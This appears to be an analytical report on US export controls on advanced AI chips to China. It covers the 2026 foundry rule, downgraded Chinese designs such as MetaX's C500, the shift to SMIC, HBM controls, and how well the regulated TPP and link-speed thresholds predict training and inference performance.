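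Laboratory testing suits the H200 because Nvidia already has a finished product and the shipment starts in the United States. A new Chinese design made in Taiwan meets neither condition. By the time a laboratory could test it, the designer would have paid for the masks and the first wafers, and TSMC would have done the work without knowing whether it could deliver the chips. Testing one sample also reveals little about later batches unless someone checks that the manufacturer permanently disabled the same circuits in each. BIS could have tried to solve these problems of cost and organisation by testing early samples, but it chose to restrict who may order.

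### The rule in force since November 2026

The presumption remains, but since 19 November 2026 Chinese designers can no longer overcome it by transistor count. According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report in a South Korean technology newspaper, the new rule closes both routes that depend on the count, the one where the foundry checks it and the one where an approved packaging company does. Both routes are closed to any designer that is located in China, Russia or another country of concern, or has an ultimate parent there, and to designers in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Without a licence, these designers can now overcome the presumption only if they are themselves approved or authorised.

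The newspaper says the change targets Chinese-owned companies that set up disguised firms in South-East Asia and split their designs into chips below the transistor limit. The limit already covered dies combined in one package, but it could not stop a customer from ordering many small packages or having the dies repackaged after delivery. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the change more broadly, saying it lets the US government oversee companies from certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere.

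The Straits Times reports that the list of approved designers includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek and Realtek, but no company from mainland China. TSMC used to check the computing power and other properties of certain Chinese designs to establish that they were outside the controls, but it can no longer rely on that check for affected customers. Under its new guidance, staff look at a customer's parent company, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries or intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe and Japan. Samsung, the other large foundry open to Chinese designers, has also suspended some shipments, according to the Financial Times.

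Designers outside the affected countries face easier requirements. BIS (2026) extended their deadline to apply for approved status to 31 December 2026, and an applicant may count as authorised for 180 days after that date. These designers can also still use the transistor limits.

For Chinese customers, the burden now falls on chips that have little to do with AI. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* (Morales, 2026) describes a threat to chips for phones, televisions and cars, many of them made on 16 and 14 nm processes that are about ten years old. Before November, a foundry could clear such a chip by showing that its transistor count was below the threshold. Foundries can still show this as easily as before, but it no longer clears the chip if the designer is Chinese. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison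 Foerster.

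## Chinese chip designs after October 2023

From 17 November 2023, Chinese designers could no longer keep a powerful chip in production at TSMC by slowing its links, as Nvidia had done with the A800 and Biren had apparently tried to do with the BR100. Without a licence, they could still order a single-die data-centre chip with a TPP of just under 2,400, about half the A100's, and links of any speed. Two Shanghai companies reportedly tried this before the end of 2023.

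### The downgraded designs sent to TSMC

Some Chinese AI chip companies were designing less powerful processors to keep their access to TSMC, according to four unnamed people cited in a Reuters report, *Chinese AI chip firms downgrading designs to secure TSMC production, sources say* (Potkin, 2024). Two of them said that MetaX and Enflame had both submitted downgraded designs in late 2023 to comply with US restrictions. The same two said that MetaX's downgraded product was called the C280, and that the company had run out of its most advanced GPU, the C500, in China earlier in 2024.

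The claim about MetaX and Enflame rests on the two of Potkin's four sources who named the companies. Only one of the four had direct knowledge of the issue, and Potkin does not say whether that person was one of the two. MetaX and Enflame did not respond to her questions, and TSMC declined to discuss individual customers. Bloomberg Law's *China AI Chipmakers Downgrade Designs to Keep TSMC Access* (2024) and Asia Times repeated the claim without their own sources.

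The dates are plausible if the companies modified chips they already had. BIS announced the new thresholds on 17 October 2023, about ten weeks before the end of the year. In 2022, T-Head had expected altering its chip to take months, so a completely new design by December is unlikely. MetaX and Enflame could have switched off arithmetic units or lowered the clock speed in that time.

The C280's computing power, link speed and die area are not publicly known, so its TPP cannot be calculated. If it was a single-die data-centre chip that needed no licence, its TPP was below 2,400. MetaX's list of its 2025 products does not include a C280, so the company may have dropped it or sold it under another name.

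Potkin's sources did not name Enflame's downgraded chip. Enflame launched an accelerator called the S60 in 2024 and had shipped 70,000 of them by mid-2025, according to the market research firm TrendForce. The launch date would fit a design submitted in late 2023, but nobody has linked the S60 to the downgraded chip.

### What is known about the C500

The C500 is better documented, mainly in MetaX's *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2025), the prospectus for its Shanghai share sale. The chip has 64 gigabytes of HBM and seven ports for MetaXLink, the company's chip-to-chip link. MetaX claims only that the C500's 16-bit computing power is in the first tier of Chinese chips.

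Two weaker sources allow rough estimates. EvoKernel's *沐曦 曦云 C500*, an entry in an anonymous online database, lists 128 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of

128 × 16 = 2,048.

Asia Times reports that the C500 does 15 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, against 19.5 trillion for the A100. The C500's TPP can't be calculated directly from this figure, because AI chips reach their highest scores in separate matrix circuits. If the C500's matrix circuits were weaker than the A100's by the same proportion, they would do 240 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 3,840, but there is no particular reason to expect the same proportion.

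Both estimates are below 4,800, so the C500 would not have needed a licence under the October 2022 rule, whatever its link speed. MetaX says MetaXLink matches the bandwidth of Nvidia's H200, which has a 900 GB/s NVLink. The database gives 200 GB/s, which is hard to reconcile with that claim and is a reason to distrust the database's other figures. If MetaX is right and the claim applies to the C500, the chip's links exceeded the 2022 bandwidth limit while its computing power was below the performance limit, the reverse of the revised BR100.

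MetaX is unlikely to have chosen this profile because of the rule. The company says that a GPU takes two to three years from design to volume production, and the C500 reached volume production in February 2024. MetaX must have settled its main features by early 2022, before BIS had published any threshold.

The two estimates lead to different licensing outcomes under the October 2023 rule. A chip with a TPP of 2,048 needs no licence if its die is larger than 640 square millimetres, a size TSMC can make. A chip with a TPP of 3,840 would need more than 2,400 square millimetres of logic silicon to avoid the licence requirement, so a single-die version would certainly be restricted.

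### Whether MetaX sold a reduced C500

According to its accounts, MetaX made 1,444 boards of the product line that includes the C500 in 2023 and 32,563 in 2024. The C500 series brought in 97 percent of the company's 2024 revenue from its main business. These figures contradict the impression Potkin's sources gave that the C500 had run out and a weaker chip was taking its place. Whatever stock ran out in early 2024 must have been a small first batch.

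Asia Times doubted that TSMC had ever mass-produced the C500, because MetaX finished basic testing only in June 2023 and planned volume production for the end of that year, after the new rule. Some foundry did make the chip, though, and MetaX bought wafers worth 83 million yuan in 2023 and 406 million yuan in 2024, so most of the wafers arrived after the new thresholds had taken effect.

The original foundry for MetaX's C500 was probably foreign. According to a timeline attached to Caixin Global's *China's AI Chip Leaders Ride IPO Wave Amid Drive for Tech Self-Sufficiency* (2025), US action in November 2024 halted C500 orders there. Washington reportedly told TSMC that same month to stop shipping certain AI chips to China. The timeline is an AI-generated summary, but the date is consistent with MetaX's purchases, which fell to 15 million yuan in the first quarter of 2025.

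If a foreign foundry supplied the C500 for a year under the October 2023 rule, it must have believed that the chip needed no licence. The C500 may have been below the limits from the start, or MetaX may have reduced its performance and kept the name. In the second case, the downgraded design that Potkin's sources described may have been much the same product as the C500 sold in 2024. MetaX says that the C500 went into production after a single tape-out (the handover of a finished layout to the foundry), so any reduction would have used the existing die, with some units switched off or a slower clock. The database's figure of 2,048 fits both explanations, but there is no direct evidence for either.

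### Companies that could still use TSMC and companies that could not

Biren and Moore Threads could not avoid the licence requirement by cutting their chips' performance, because both had been on the Entity List since October 2023. TSMC would have needed a licence to make Biren's BR100 however much Biren reduced its computing power.

The listing affected design work as well as manufacturing. Moore Threads told investors it had to find new suppliers, which could raise its costs and slow its research, according to Global Neighbours' *Chinese Chipmaker Moore Threads Gets Fast Track Approval to $1.1 Billion IPO*. Asia Business Daily's *No Effect from US Sanctions...?* adds that the company had trouble finding a foundry and that the listing restricted its access to American chip-design software. Designers prepare a layout for one manufacturing process, so Moore Threads could not send its existing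 files to a different foundry without reworking them.

From October 2023, MetaX, Enflame and T-Head could use one of the best foundries in the world as long as they limited their chips' performance. Biren and Moore Threads had no reason to limit performance, but they had to find a foundry in China that could make their chips.

China had very little capacity to make advanced GPUs. Two of Potkin's four sources said that only SMIC could make them in large volumes, and that until recently it had reserved all of this capacity for Huawei. Three of the four said that SMIC had agreed in 2024 to give a limited share to AI chip companies that Washington had directly sanctioned. An Entity Listing therefore seems to have helped a company get capacity at SMIC, while unlisted companies were expected to keep using TSMC.

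Cambricon, a state-backed designer, was one of the companies that received a share. The sources said it had been struggling since the United States restricted it in late 2022. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2025 was 1.11 billion yuan, almost as much as the 1.17 billion it earned in all of 2024, according to MetaX's prospectus. The jump could have come from more capacity at SMIC or from the sale of inventory that Cambricon had built up earlier.

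Unlisted companies also turned to suppliers other than TSMC. According to TrendForce, MetaX started its next chip, the C600, in February 2024, a few months after it had reportedly sent its downgraded design to Taiwan. MetaX planned the C600 for Chinese suppliers from the start. Potkin reported that the company also won government funding in May 2024 to develop an AI training chip made in China.

### The move to Chinese foundries

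MetaX's prospectus shows such a move in unusual detail, although it identifies the main suppliers only by letter. In 2024 the largest was "Company D", which received 398 million yuan for wafers and processing. In the first quarter of 2025 Company D was no longer among the top five, and "Company C" had replaced it as the wafer supplier, receiving only 15 million yuan. Company D was most likely the foreign foundry that stopped taking orders, and Company C is most likely a Chinese one.

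MetaX built up stock before it lost its foundry, and its sales continued for at least a year afterwards. It made more than twice as many C500-series boards in 2024 as it sold, and told investors that the surplus was a strategic reserve in view of the international situation. In the first quarter of 2025 it made another 6,058 boards while buying hardly any wafers, so it must have been using silicon it already had. Its revenue more than doubled to 1.6 billion yuan in 2025, with the C500 still the main product, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese GPU Maker MetaX Doubles Revenue Amid Push for Domestic Chips* (2026).

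MetaX sent the C600 layout to the foundry in October 2024, a month before its C500 orders stopped, and expected the first chips back about seven months later, in May 2025. A leading foundry usually takes three or four months. TrendForce reported that volume production of the "fully domestically produced" chip was due in the first half of 2026, more than two years after the project began.

Neither MetaX nor the press reports on the C600 name the foundry. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, describes the chip's design, manufacture, packaging and testing as domestic. SMIC is the most likely manufacturer, since Potkin's sources knew of no other Chinese foundry that could do the work in volume. For the same reason, SMIC is also the most likely manufacturer for Biren, which says it has replaced its foreign suppliers. Biren expected to begin volume production of its BR166 in the second half of 2025, according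 to Pandaily's *Biren Technology Begins IPO Today*.

Moore Threads also found a manufacturer. *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (Global Times, 2026) reports that Moore Threads has sold its S5000 GPU on a large scale and that the chips are installed in Beijing, Wuxi, Hangzhou and other cities. Global Times is a state newspaper and the article relays the company's account, but by then Moore Threads was listed in Shanghai and had to publish its revenue.

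Chips that SMIC makes in China can still fall under the US foreign direct product rule if they meet the thresholds, because its factories contain American equipment. In May 2025 BIS issued guidance on how its rules apply to advanced Chinese chips, and MetaX warned investors that this extended the risk to every company in the supply chain. But the United States has no practical way to make SMIC refuse Chinese customers' orders for chips with a TPP above the threshold. The guidance does more to deter buyers and suppliers outside China.

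### Whether performance rose above the US limits

A Chinese designer using a Chinese foundry could ignore the US thresholds, but the available specifications only partly show such chips exceeding them. The table includes the 2022 BR100 for comparison.

| Chip | TPP | Chip-to-chip link | Memory | Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biren BR100 (2022) | 16,384 | 512 GB/s | 64 GB HBM | TSMC |
| Moore Threads S4000 (2023) | 1,600 | MTLink, speed not given | 48 GB GDDR6, 768 GB/s | Not named |
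| MetaX C500 (2024) | 2,048, from a weak source | 200 GB/s in the same source; MetaX claims H200 level for its link | 64 GB HBM | Not named, probably foreign |
| Moore Threads S5000 | No figure on the product page | MTLink, speed not given | No figure on the product page | Not named |
| MetaX C600 (2025) | Not given | MetaXLink, speed not given | 144 GB HBM | Chinese |
| Moore Threads Huashan (announced 2025) | Above the H100's 15,800, if the company is right | MTLink, speed not given | HBM, amount not given | Not named |

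Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest Chinese competitor unveils cutting-edge new AI GPUs* and Wccftech's *Moore Threads Unveils MTT S4000 GPU* list the S4000 at 200 trillion 8-bit and 100 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Either rate gives a TPP of 1,600.

Moore Threads is much vaguer about the S5000. On its product page, *MTT S5000*, the company compares the chip with "leading international flagship products" and claims, for example, at least 74 percent of their performance in core training tasks. Footnotes list three baselines, with 989, 148 and 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which match the H100, H20 and A100. The H20's TPP is only 148 × 16 = 2,368, so a chip could beat the H20 and still be far weaker than the H100. The page does not make clear which baseline applies to which claim.

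Moore Threads presented its Huashan chip in December 2025. According to TrendForce, the company's founder said it outperforms the H100 and H200 in computing power, memory bandwidth and memory capacity, but the company withheld the full specifications. If the computing-power claim holds for dense 16-bit arithmetic, Huashan's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 limit and roughly matches or exceeds that of Biren's TSMC-made chip from 2022.

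In mid-2025, most leading Chinese companies' main products performed 100 to 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second and had links of 200 to 400 GB/s, according to MetaX's comparison of its competitors. The comparison includes Cambricon, Biren, Moore Threads and Iluvatar CoreX, a Shanghai GPU designer founded in 2015. If the figures are for dense operations, the throughput range corresponds to a TPP of 1,600 to 4,800.

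Those two numbers also appear in the US rule, but probably by coincidence, since they are round. Some of the companies in the comparison had been cut off from TSMC whatever their chips' performance, so they had nothing to gain by staying under the 4,800 threshold. MetaX was also selling shares, which gave it a reason to make its competitors look weak.

Most Chinese chips had link speeds well below 600 GB/s, although US rules would have permitted faster links on most of them throughout. The 2022 rule allowed links of any speed on chips with a score below 4,800, and from November 2023 no US threshold limited link speeds on data-centre chips. MetaX attributes the slower links to Chinese companies lagging behind in this technology, and the timing of the rules supports that explanation.

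### Capacity and yield at SMIC

The manufacturing process now sets the practical limit for chips made in China. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) put SMIC about five years behind TSMC. SMIC's 7 nm-class process was shipping in 2023, whereas TSMC had reached 7 nm in 2018 and 5 nm in 2020. The report also cited rumours that SMIC's yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work, was poor, especially for large dies like those used in AI chips. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, from the same research firm, SemiAnalysis, later repeated that yields on SMIC's 7 nm-class processes were poor.

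Yield depends heavily on the size of the die. In a simple model where defects fall at random on the wafer, the share of dies without a defect is

Y = e^(−D × A),

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die in square centimetres. The next table applies this to two dies with a TPP just under 2,400. The smaller packs its arithmetic as tightly as Biren's BR104, and the larger has the minimum area that the October 2023 rule demands. The defect rates are illustrative, since SMIC does not publish its own.

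| Die area | Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.5 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| 157 mm² | 85% | 46% |
| 750 mm² | 47% | 2% |

Real yields are higher than this, because designers include spare units and switch off the faulty ones. Still, the comparison explains why a chip adapted to the US thresholds is poorly suited to a foundry with low yields. The density limit favored large dies with little computing power, which TSMC could make at an acceptable cost. At SMIC, designers do better with small, dense dies, joining several in one package when they need more performance.

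Moore Threads' newest designs fit this pattern. Its Huagang architecture, on which Huashan is based, increases computing power per unit of area by 50 percent, according to TechNode's *Moore Threads unveils new Huagang GPU architecture at MUSA developer conference* (2025). Huashan also seems to consist of two dies, according to a Wccftech report that TrendForce cites. Nvidia and AMD have also moved toward multi-die designs without any such pressure, so poor yields are not necessarily why Huashan would have two dies.

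Manufacturing capacity matters as much as yield, and Huawei gets priority. Huawei aims to produce 750,000 Ascend 950PR accelerators in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions*. The company has been building its own factories, which SemiAnalysis expects to free some of SMIC's capacity for other companies such as Cambricon. How much capacity the smaller GPU companies have received is unknown. MetaX told investors in 2025 that US policy was restricting its access to advanced manufacturing and HBM.

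### The December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory

Until the end of 2024, a Chinese designer could buy HBM abroad without a US licence if it was not on the Entity List. In December 2024, BIS added HBM to entry 3A090 as a separate item, 3A090.c, with a threshold of its own:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB/s ÷ area of the stack in square millimetres.

An HBM stack needs a licence if its bandwidth divided by its area is more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre. BIS set this threshold to cover every type of HBM then in production. Each of the BR100's four stacks, for example, delivers about 410 GB/s from roughly 110 square millimetres, which gives 3.7. The foreign direct product rule extends the control to stacks made in South Korea, where most HBM is made.

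The entry does not cover HBM already mounted in a package with a processor, because the package counts as a processor and has its own thresholds. A Chinese designer whose chip was below those thresholds could therefore have the memory added in Taiwan and import the finished part. A chip made at SMIC needs its memory in China as a separate stack, which the new rule restricts. Companies that had avoided the TPP limit by moving to a Chinese foundry were thus the most exposed to the memory limit.

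MetaX's purchases show no immediate shortage of HBM. The company spent 338 million yuan on HBM in 2024 and 101 million in the first quarter of 2025, a higher rate than in 2024, even though its wafer purchases had collapsed. It had also paid wafer and HBM suppliers in advance to secure future deliveries. MetaX bought almost all its HBM from a supplier it calls "Company A", and the accounts do not show whether that supplier was delivering from abroad or from stock already in China.

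Huawei also depended on foreign memory. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* points out that Huawei's Ascend chips, often presented as Chinese products, used HBM from Korea. MetaX's C600 may also use foreign memory. It has 144 gigabytes of HBM3e, and when MetaX showed the chip in July 2025, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron made that type in volume. MetaX says it has made some progress in finding Chinese memory suppliers, which is not the same as claiming that the C600's memory is Chinese.

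A designer can avoid the control by using ordinary graphics memory. Each of the S4000's twelve GDDR6 packages delivers 64 GB/s and covers about 168 square millimetres, a density of about 0.4 GB/s per square millimetre. Together they provide 768 GB/s, less than half the bandwidth of the BR100's four HBM stacks. This is a serious drawback for a chip that runs language models, because memory bandwidth limits how fast it can produce text for a single user.

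### Which design choices the thresholds explain

Moore Threads cannot have chosen the S4000's TPP or memory in response to BIS's rules, although the specifications suggest that it did. The chip's TPP of 1,600 equals one of the thresholds that BIS had announced two months before the chip appeared, but two months is too short to design a chip, and a TPP of exactly 1,600 counts as reaching the threshold. Moore Threads was also already on the Entity List. The chip's GDDR6 memory escapes a control that BIS introduced a year later, but GDDR6 is the normal memory for graphics cards, which the company also makes.

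The S5000 and the C600 both support 8-bit floating-point numbers, another change without a regulatory motive. If a chip does twice as many operations at 8 bits as at 16, its TPP is the same at both precisions. Designers add the format because AI developers such as DeepSeek now train and run models with it.

The downgraded designs of late 2023 are still the strongest evidence that the thresholds caused design changes. Designers had no commercial reason to reduce performance, the designs came weeks after the rule, and two people told Reuters that the purpose was compliance. Without a specification, however, no one can check how close to the limits the designers went.

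The export controls only partly explain the move to Chinese foundries. Mishel Kondi, an analyst at the security research group C4ADS, told Tom's Hardware that China's drive for self-sufficiency predates the controls, and pointed to the Made in China 2025 plan of 2015. That drive explains the subsidies and the government's interest but not the timing of the move, since MetaX kept buying from its original foundry until US action reportedly stopped the orders. MetaX says it prepared a Chinese supply chain early because of its assessment of international policy.

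The performance thresholds were only one part of US export controls. Biren and Moore Threads had to leave TSMC because the United States had put them on the Entity List, and no reduction in TPP would have let them stay. MetaX apparently could meet the thresholds but lost its foundry anyway. By the time the C600 was ready, the main risk for a Chinese designer at TSMC was that the United States would change the conditions again during a chip's development.

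## How well the regulated numbers predict AI performance

Depending on the workload, a chip just below a threshold can perform almost as well as one just above it or much worse. Neither the October 2022 rule nor its October 2023 replacement limits a processor's memory bandwidth, which often determines how fast a chip can run a trained language model.

### What training sends over the links

Companies usually split the training of a large model in two ways at once. In data parallelism, groups of chips work on different portions of the training text, and after every step they add up the corrections from each group. In tensor parallelism, several chips each calculate part of a layer's result, and they must add the parts together before they can start the next layer. Both methods use an exchange called an all-reduce, which adds up numbers from all the chips and gives every chip the total.

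Tensor parallelism splits each layer across several chips, which need fast links because they exchange data in every layer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that one such exchange takes about 0.2 milliseconds among eight chips joined by NVLink, and that tensor parallelism runs 10 to 30 times slower with only PCI Express between the chips. It advises against splitting a layer across more than two chips connected by PCI Express alone.

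Traffic between servers normally goes through network cards instead of NVLink. *Layered gradient accumulation and modular pipeline parallelism* (2021) lists 50 GB/s per A100 for a typical network connection, one-twelfth of the NVLink speed. Engineers therefore tend to keep tensor parallelism inside a server and use the network for less frequent exchanges. Slowing NVLink, as Nvidia did for the A800, does not slow that network. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) measured similar speeds between servers whether the GPUs inside them used NVLink or only PCI Express.

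### What the cuts cost in training

A slower link reduces performance less when a chip does more arithmetic for each byte it exchanges. *Layered gradient accumulation* calculates that an A100 does 484 operations in the time its NVLink moves one byte (counting a gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes). A cut from 600 to 400 GB/s raises that figure to 726. A job that does far more than 726 operations per byte spends most of its time calculating and loses little from the cut.

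Tensor parallelism on a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, is such a job. A layer that represents each fragment of text as h numbers has about 12h² parameters. Training takes six operations per parameter for each fragment, or 72h² in all, which t chips share equally. The chips also do four all-reduces per layer on h numbers of 16 bits. With the usual method, each chip sends and receives 32h(t − 1)/t bytes in total, so

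operations per byte = 72h² ÷ 32h(t − 1) = 2.25h ÷ (t − 1).

GPT-3 has an h of 12,288, which gives about 3,950 operations per byte on eight chips. The table applies this ratio to three pairs of chips and lists times in microseconds for one layer and one fragment of text. The calculation assumes that arithmetic and links both run at full speed and that the chips never calculate while they exchange data.

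| Change | Arithmetic | Exchange before | Exchange after | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to A800, NVLink 600 to 400 GB/s | 4.36 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 6% |
| BR100, BLink 512 to 448 GB/s | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 5% |
| H100 to H800, NVLink 900 to 400 GB/s | 1.37 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 27% |

The BR100's row leaves out PCI Express, which accounts for 128 GB/s of both the original 640 GB/s total and the reduced 576 GB/s total. The row also overstates the loss in the eight-chip server Biren described, because each chip needs only seven BLinks to reach the others. The H800 loses the most because Nvidia cut its link bandwidth by more than half and because its arithmetic units are three times as fast as the A100's, so they finish sooner and then have to wait for the links.

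These figures are rough because training software can overlap some of the exchange with arithmetic, which reduces the loss, while a model with narrower layers exchanges more data for the same amount of arithmetic. If h were one-third as large, the A800 would need 14 percent more time than the A100. Even a job that did nothing but exchange data over the affected links would take only 50 percent longer on the A800, and 11 percent longer on a BR100 cut from 640 to 576 GB/s.

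Larger differences in link speed can matter much more. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) projects that a cluster of H100s trains GPT-3 about four times as fast as a cluster of A100s, and that connecting the H100 servers through Nvidia's NVLink Switch system instead of an ordinary network doubles the speed again. The chips in both H100 clusters have the same TPP.

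### How developers worked with slow links

Developers can also adapt their software to slow links. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained on a few thousand H800s, and Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute its success partly to dividing the work among the chips in a way that made up for the slower links. American researchers have done similar work on Frontier, a US government supercomputer built with AMD chips. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) reports that NVLink in an A100 server has nearly three times the bandwidth of the links between Frontier's GPUs, and that the network between A100 servers is twice as fast as Frontier's. Both gaps are wider than the one between the A100 and the A800.

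Computing power alone predicts training speed poorly when chips differ in other ways. *Dissecting the Runtime Performance of the Training, Fine-tuning, and Inference* (2023) compared A800 servers with servers using RTX 4090 gaming cards. The A800 trained models more than 50 times as fast in every case except those using quantization, a technique that stores numbers in fewer bits to save memory. Yet the RTX 4090 has a slightly higher computing score, about 5,300 against the A800's 4,992. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory against the A800's 80, and no NVLink, so the test cannot separate the effect of links from that of memory. Still, the result suggests that the 2022 link-speed condition, despite its faults, helped distinguish gaming cards from training chips.

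The A800 and the revised BR100 lost little training speed, and even the H800 kept most of its speed. A GPU just below 600 GB/s was nearly as useful for training as one just above it, provided it kept its computing power.

### Prefill and decoding

A language model answers a request in two phases that put very different demands on a chip. It first processes the whole prompt (prefill), then produces the answer one token, or fragment of text, at a time (decoding).

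During prefill, all the prompt's tokens are already known, so the chip can process them together. It reads each parameter from memory once and uses it for every token. The example model from earlier, with 7 billion 16-bit parameters, does about 14 trillion operations on a prompt of 1,000 tokens. At 280 TOPS that takes 50 milliseconds, while reading the model's 14 gigabytes at 1,400 GB/s takes only 10, so computing power sets the speed.

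During decoding, each new token depends on the one before it, so the chip has to read all 14 gigabytes again for every token. For a single user, memory bandwidth therefore sets the speed. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025) reports that, across the industry, earlier accelerators concentrated on multiplying one large table by another, while generative models rely more on multiplying a table by a single column of numbers, which requires more memory bandwidth for the same amount of arithmetic.

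A company can serve several users at once and use each parameter for all of them. With 16-bit parameters, each token takes about one operation per byte read, so arithmetic and memory take equally long when

tokens processed together = operations per second ÷ bytes read per second.

For the example chip, that is 280 trillion ÷ 1.4 trillion, or 200. With fewer than 200 users, memory bandwidth limits decoding. It can remain the limit with more users, because the chip also has to read stored intermediate results separately for each conversation.

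Chip designers can exploit the difference between prefill and decoding. *SPAD* (2025) proposes a specialised chip for each, with architectures similar enough to run largely the same software. The decoding chip can do without much of the computing power that the US thresholds limit.

*LLMCompass* (2024) describes a Princeton University simulator that takes a description of a chip, searches for the best way to schedule a language model on it, and estimates the running time and silicon area. Its estimates for running language models differed from measurements on real hardware by 4.1 percent on average. An earlier version of the paper, *A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (2023), compared five designs with the GA100, the die inside the A100. One design took 3.25 times as long as the GA100 for prefill but was only 0.1 percent slower at decoding, and it used 57.8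 percent of the area.

An A100 with its computing power reduced by that factor would have a TPP of about 1,540, low enough to need no licence under the October 2023 thresholds, whatever its performance density. If it kept its memory bandwidth, a single user would hardly notice a difference in speed once the model's answer began to appear.

### Designing a chip to fit the rules

*Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025) was the first study of how the US thresholds affect chip architecture. The two Princeton researchers identified the chip features that the rules limit (TPP, link speed and performance density), then systematically searched compliant designs. They judged these designs by how fast each ran language models, and compared the best with a baseline chip that the rules restrict.

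The best compliant designs beat the restricted chip by 4 percent in prefill and 27 percent in decoding, so a chip that complies with the controls can run a language model better than one they restrict. These designs have only been modelled, and a company building one would have to find a foundry, obtain the memory and pay for development.

The two percentages differ because a limit on TPP caps the arithmetic available for prefill, so designers can speed up prefill only by keeping the arithmetic units busier. Decoding depends mainly on memory bandwidth, which the rules leave designers free to increase.

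The 4 percent gain also helps show which rule the designs could satisfy. If the restricted chip was in the A100's class, no single-die data-centre chip outside both tiers of the October 2023 rule could have matched it in prefill, because such a chip has less than half the A100's computing power. A chip with the same computing power but slower links, which the October 2022 rule allowed, could have matched it. So could a package with several thousand square millimetres of silicon, but it would have cost much more.

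Ning and Wentzlaff also tested how well theoretical computing power predicts performance. Two designs with the same computing power can run the same model at different speeds because they differ in memory bandwidth, cache and the arrangement of their arithmetic units. When the researchers also held some of these features constant, the range of speeds became 42.4 times narrower for the best combination they tried. This figure describes how much the designs varied, so it does not mean that a combined threshold would predict every chip's performance 42 times better.

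In his doctoral thesis, *Computer Architecture Under Economic Constraints* (2025), Ning writes that the current rules seem counterintuitive to chip architects. Architects normally try to get the most performance from the least silicon, because silicon costs money, but the density limit gives them a reason to use more silicon for the same performance.

### Nvidia's H20

Nvidia had already sold a chip of this kind in China, the H20, which had a small fraction of the standard H100's computing power but more and faster memory. The H20's TPP of 2,368 is about 1 percent below the limit of 2,400. Its die covers 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 2.9, against a limit of 3.2 for that TPP. It kept the H100's 900 GB/s NVLink because the rules no longer limited interconnect bandwidth.

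The next table shows estimates of how fast each chip could run the 7-billion-parameter model for one user, based on the chip's peak 16-bit computing power and memory bandwidth. Actual speeds are lower than these estimates.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Prefill, 1,000 tokens | Decoding, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,039 GB/s | 45 ms | 6.9 ms |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 GB/s | 95 ms | 3.5 ms |
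| H100 | about 15,800 | 3,350 GB/s | 14 ms | 4.2 ms |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 GB/s | 14 ms | 2.9 ms |

The H20 has the lowest TPP of the four but decodes faster than the A100 and the H100, both of which needed a licence. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, the H20 would take about 1.8 seconds, the H100 2.1 and the A100 3.5. The H100 is faster than the H20 when the prompt is long and the answer short. For a 20,000-token prompt and a 100-token answer, the H20 would take about 2.2 seconds and the H100 0.7.

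The H100 also does better when a company serves many users at once. By the formula above, arithmetic speed becomes the limit at about 37 tokens processed together on the H20 and about 295 on the H100. A busy service could therefore get far more work out of an H100 than the single-user figures suggest, unless reading each user's intermediate results slowed it down.

The H20 is weaker at training, which mostly needs computing power, but Chinese companies still used it for that. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) cites Hunyuan-Large, a language model that Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent's documentation lists H20s as the training chips, and its published training script is set up for servers of eight GPUs on a fast network. Gupta and colleagues argue that the H20's 96 gigabytes of memory helped, because chips that hold more of a model lose less time exchanging data. They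 conclude that better software can overcome a hardware threshold.

The case shows that a company could train a large model on chips below the threshold, but it doesn't show how much the training cost. Gupta and colleagues put the H20's performance at three-quarters of the H100's, but its 16-bit computing power is only 15 percent of the H100's. For work that depends on arithmetic alone, Tencent would have needed almost seven H20s to replace one H100. TPP predicted this disadvantage fairly well but was a very poor predictor of the H20's decoding speed.

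Buyers can make up for a weak chip by ordering more, so price matters too. The B300, Nvidia's best chip of 2025, had 23.6 times the TPP of the H20, but Del Sozzo and colleagues found that it had only 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar.

### The H20 licence requirement of 2025

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia disclosed that the requirement also covered any other circuit with the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The H20 was still below the thresholds in 3A090, which had not changed. The government had imposed the requirement by letter to the company, as it had done before October 2022, and based it on two properties that the published test for processors left out.

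Later that year, the Trump administration said it would allow H20 sales. In December, *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank IFP, reported that the chip still required a licence and that the government had approved only limited quantities. By then Chinese regulators had banned H20 imports, ostensibly to encourage companies to use domestic chips.

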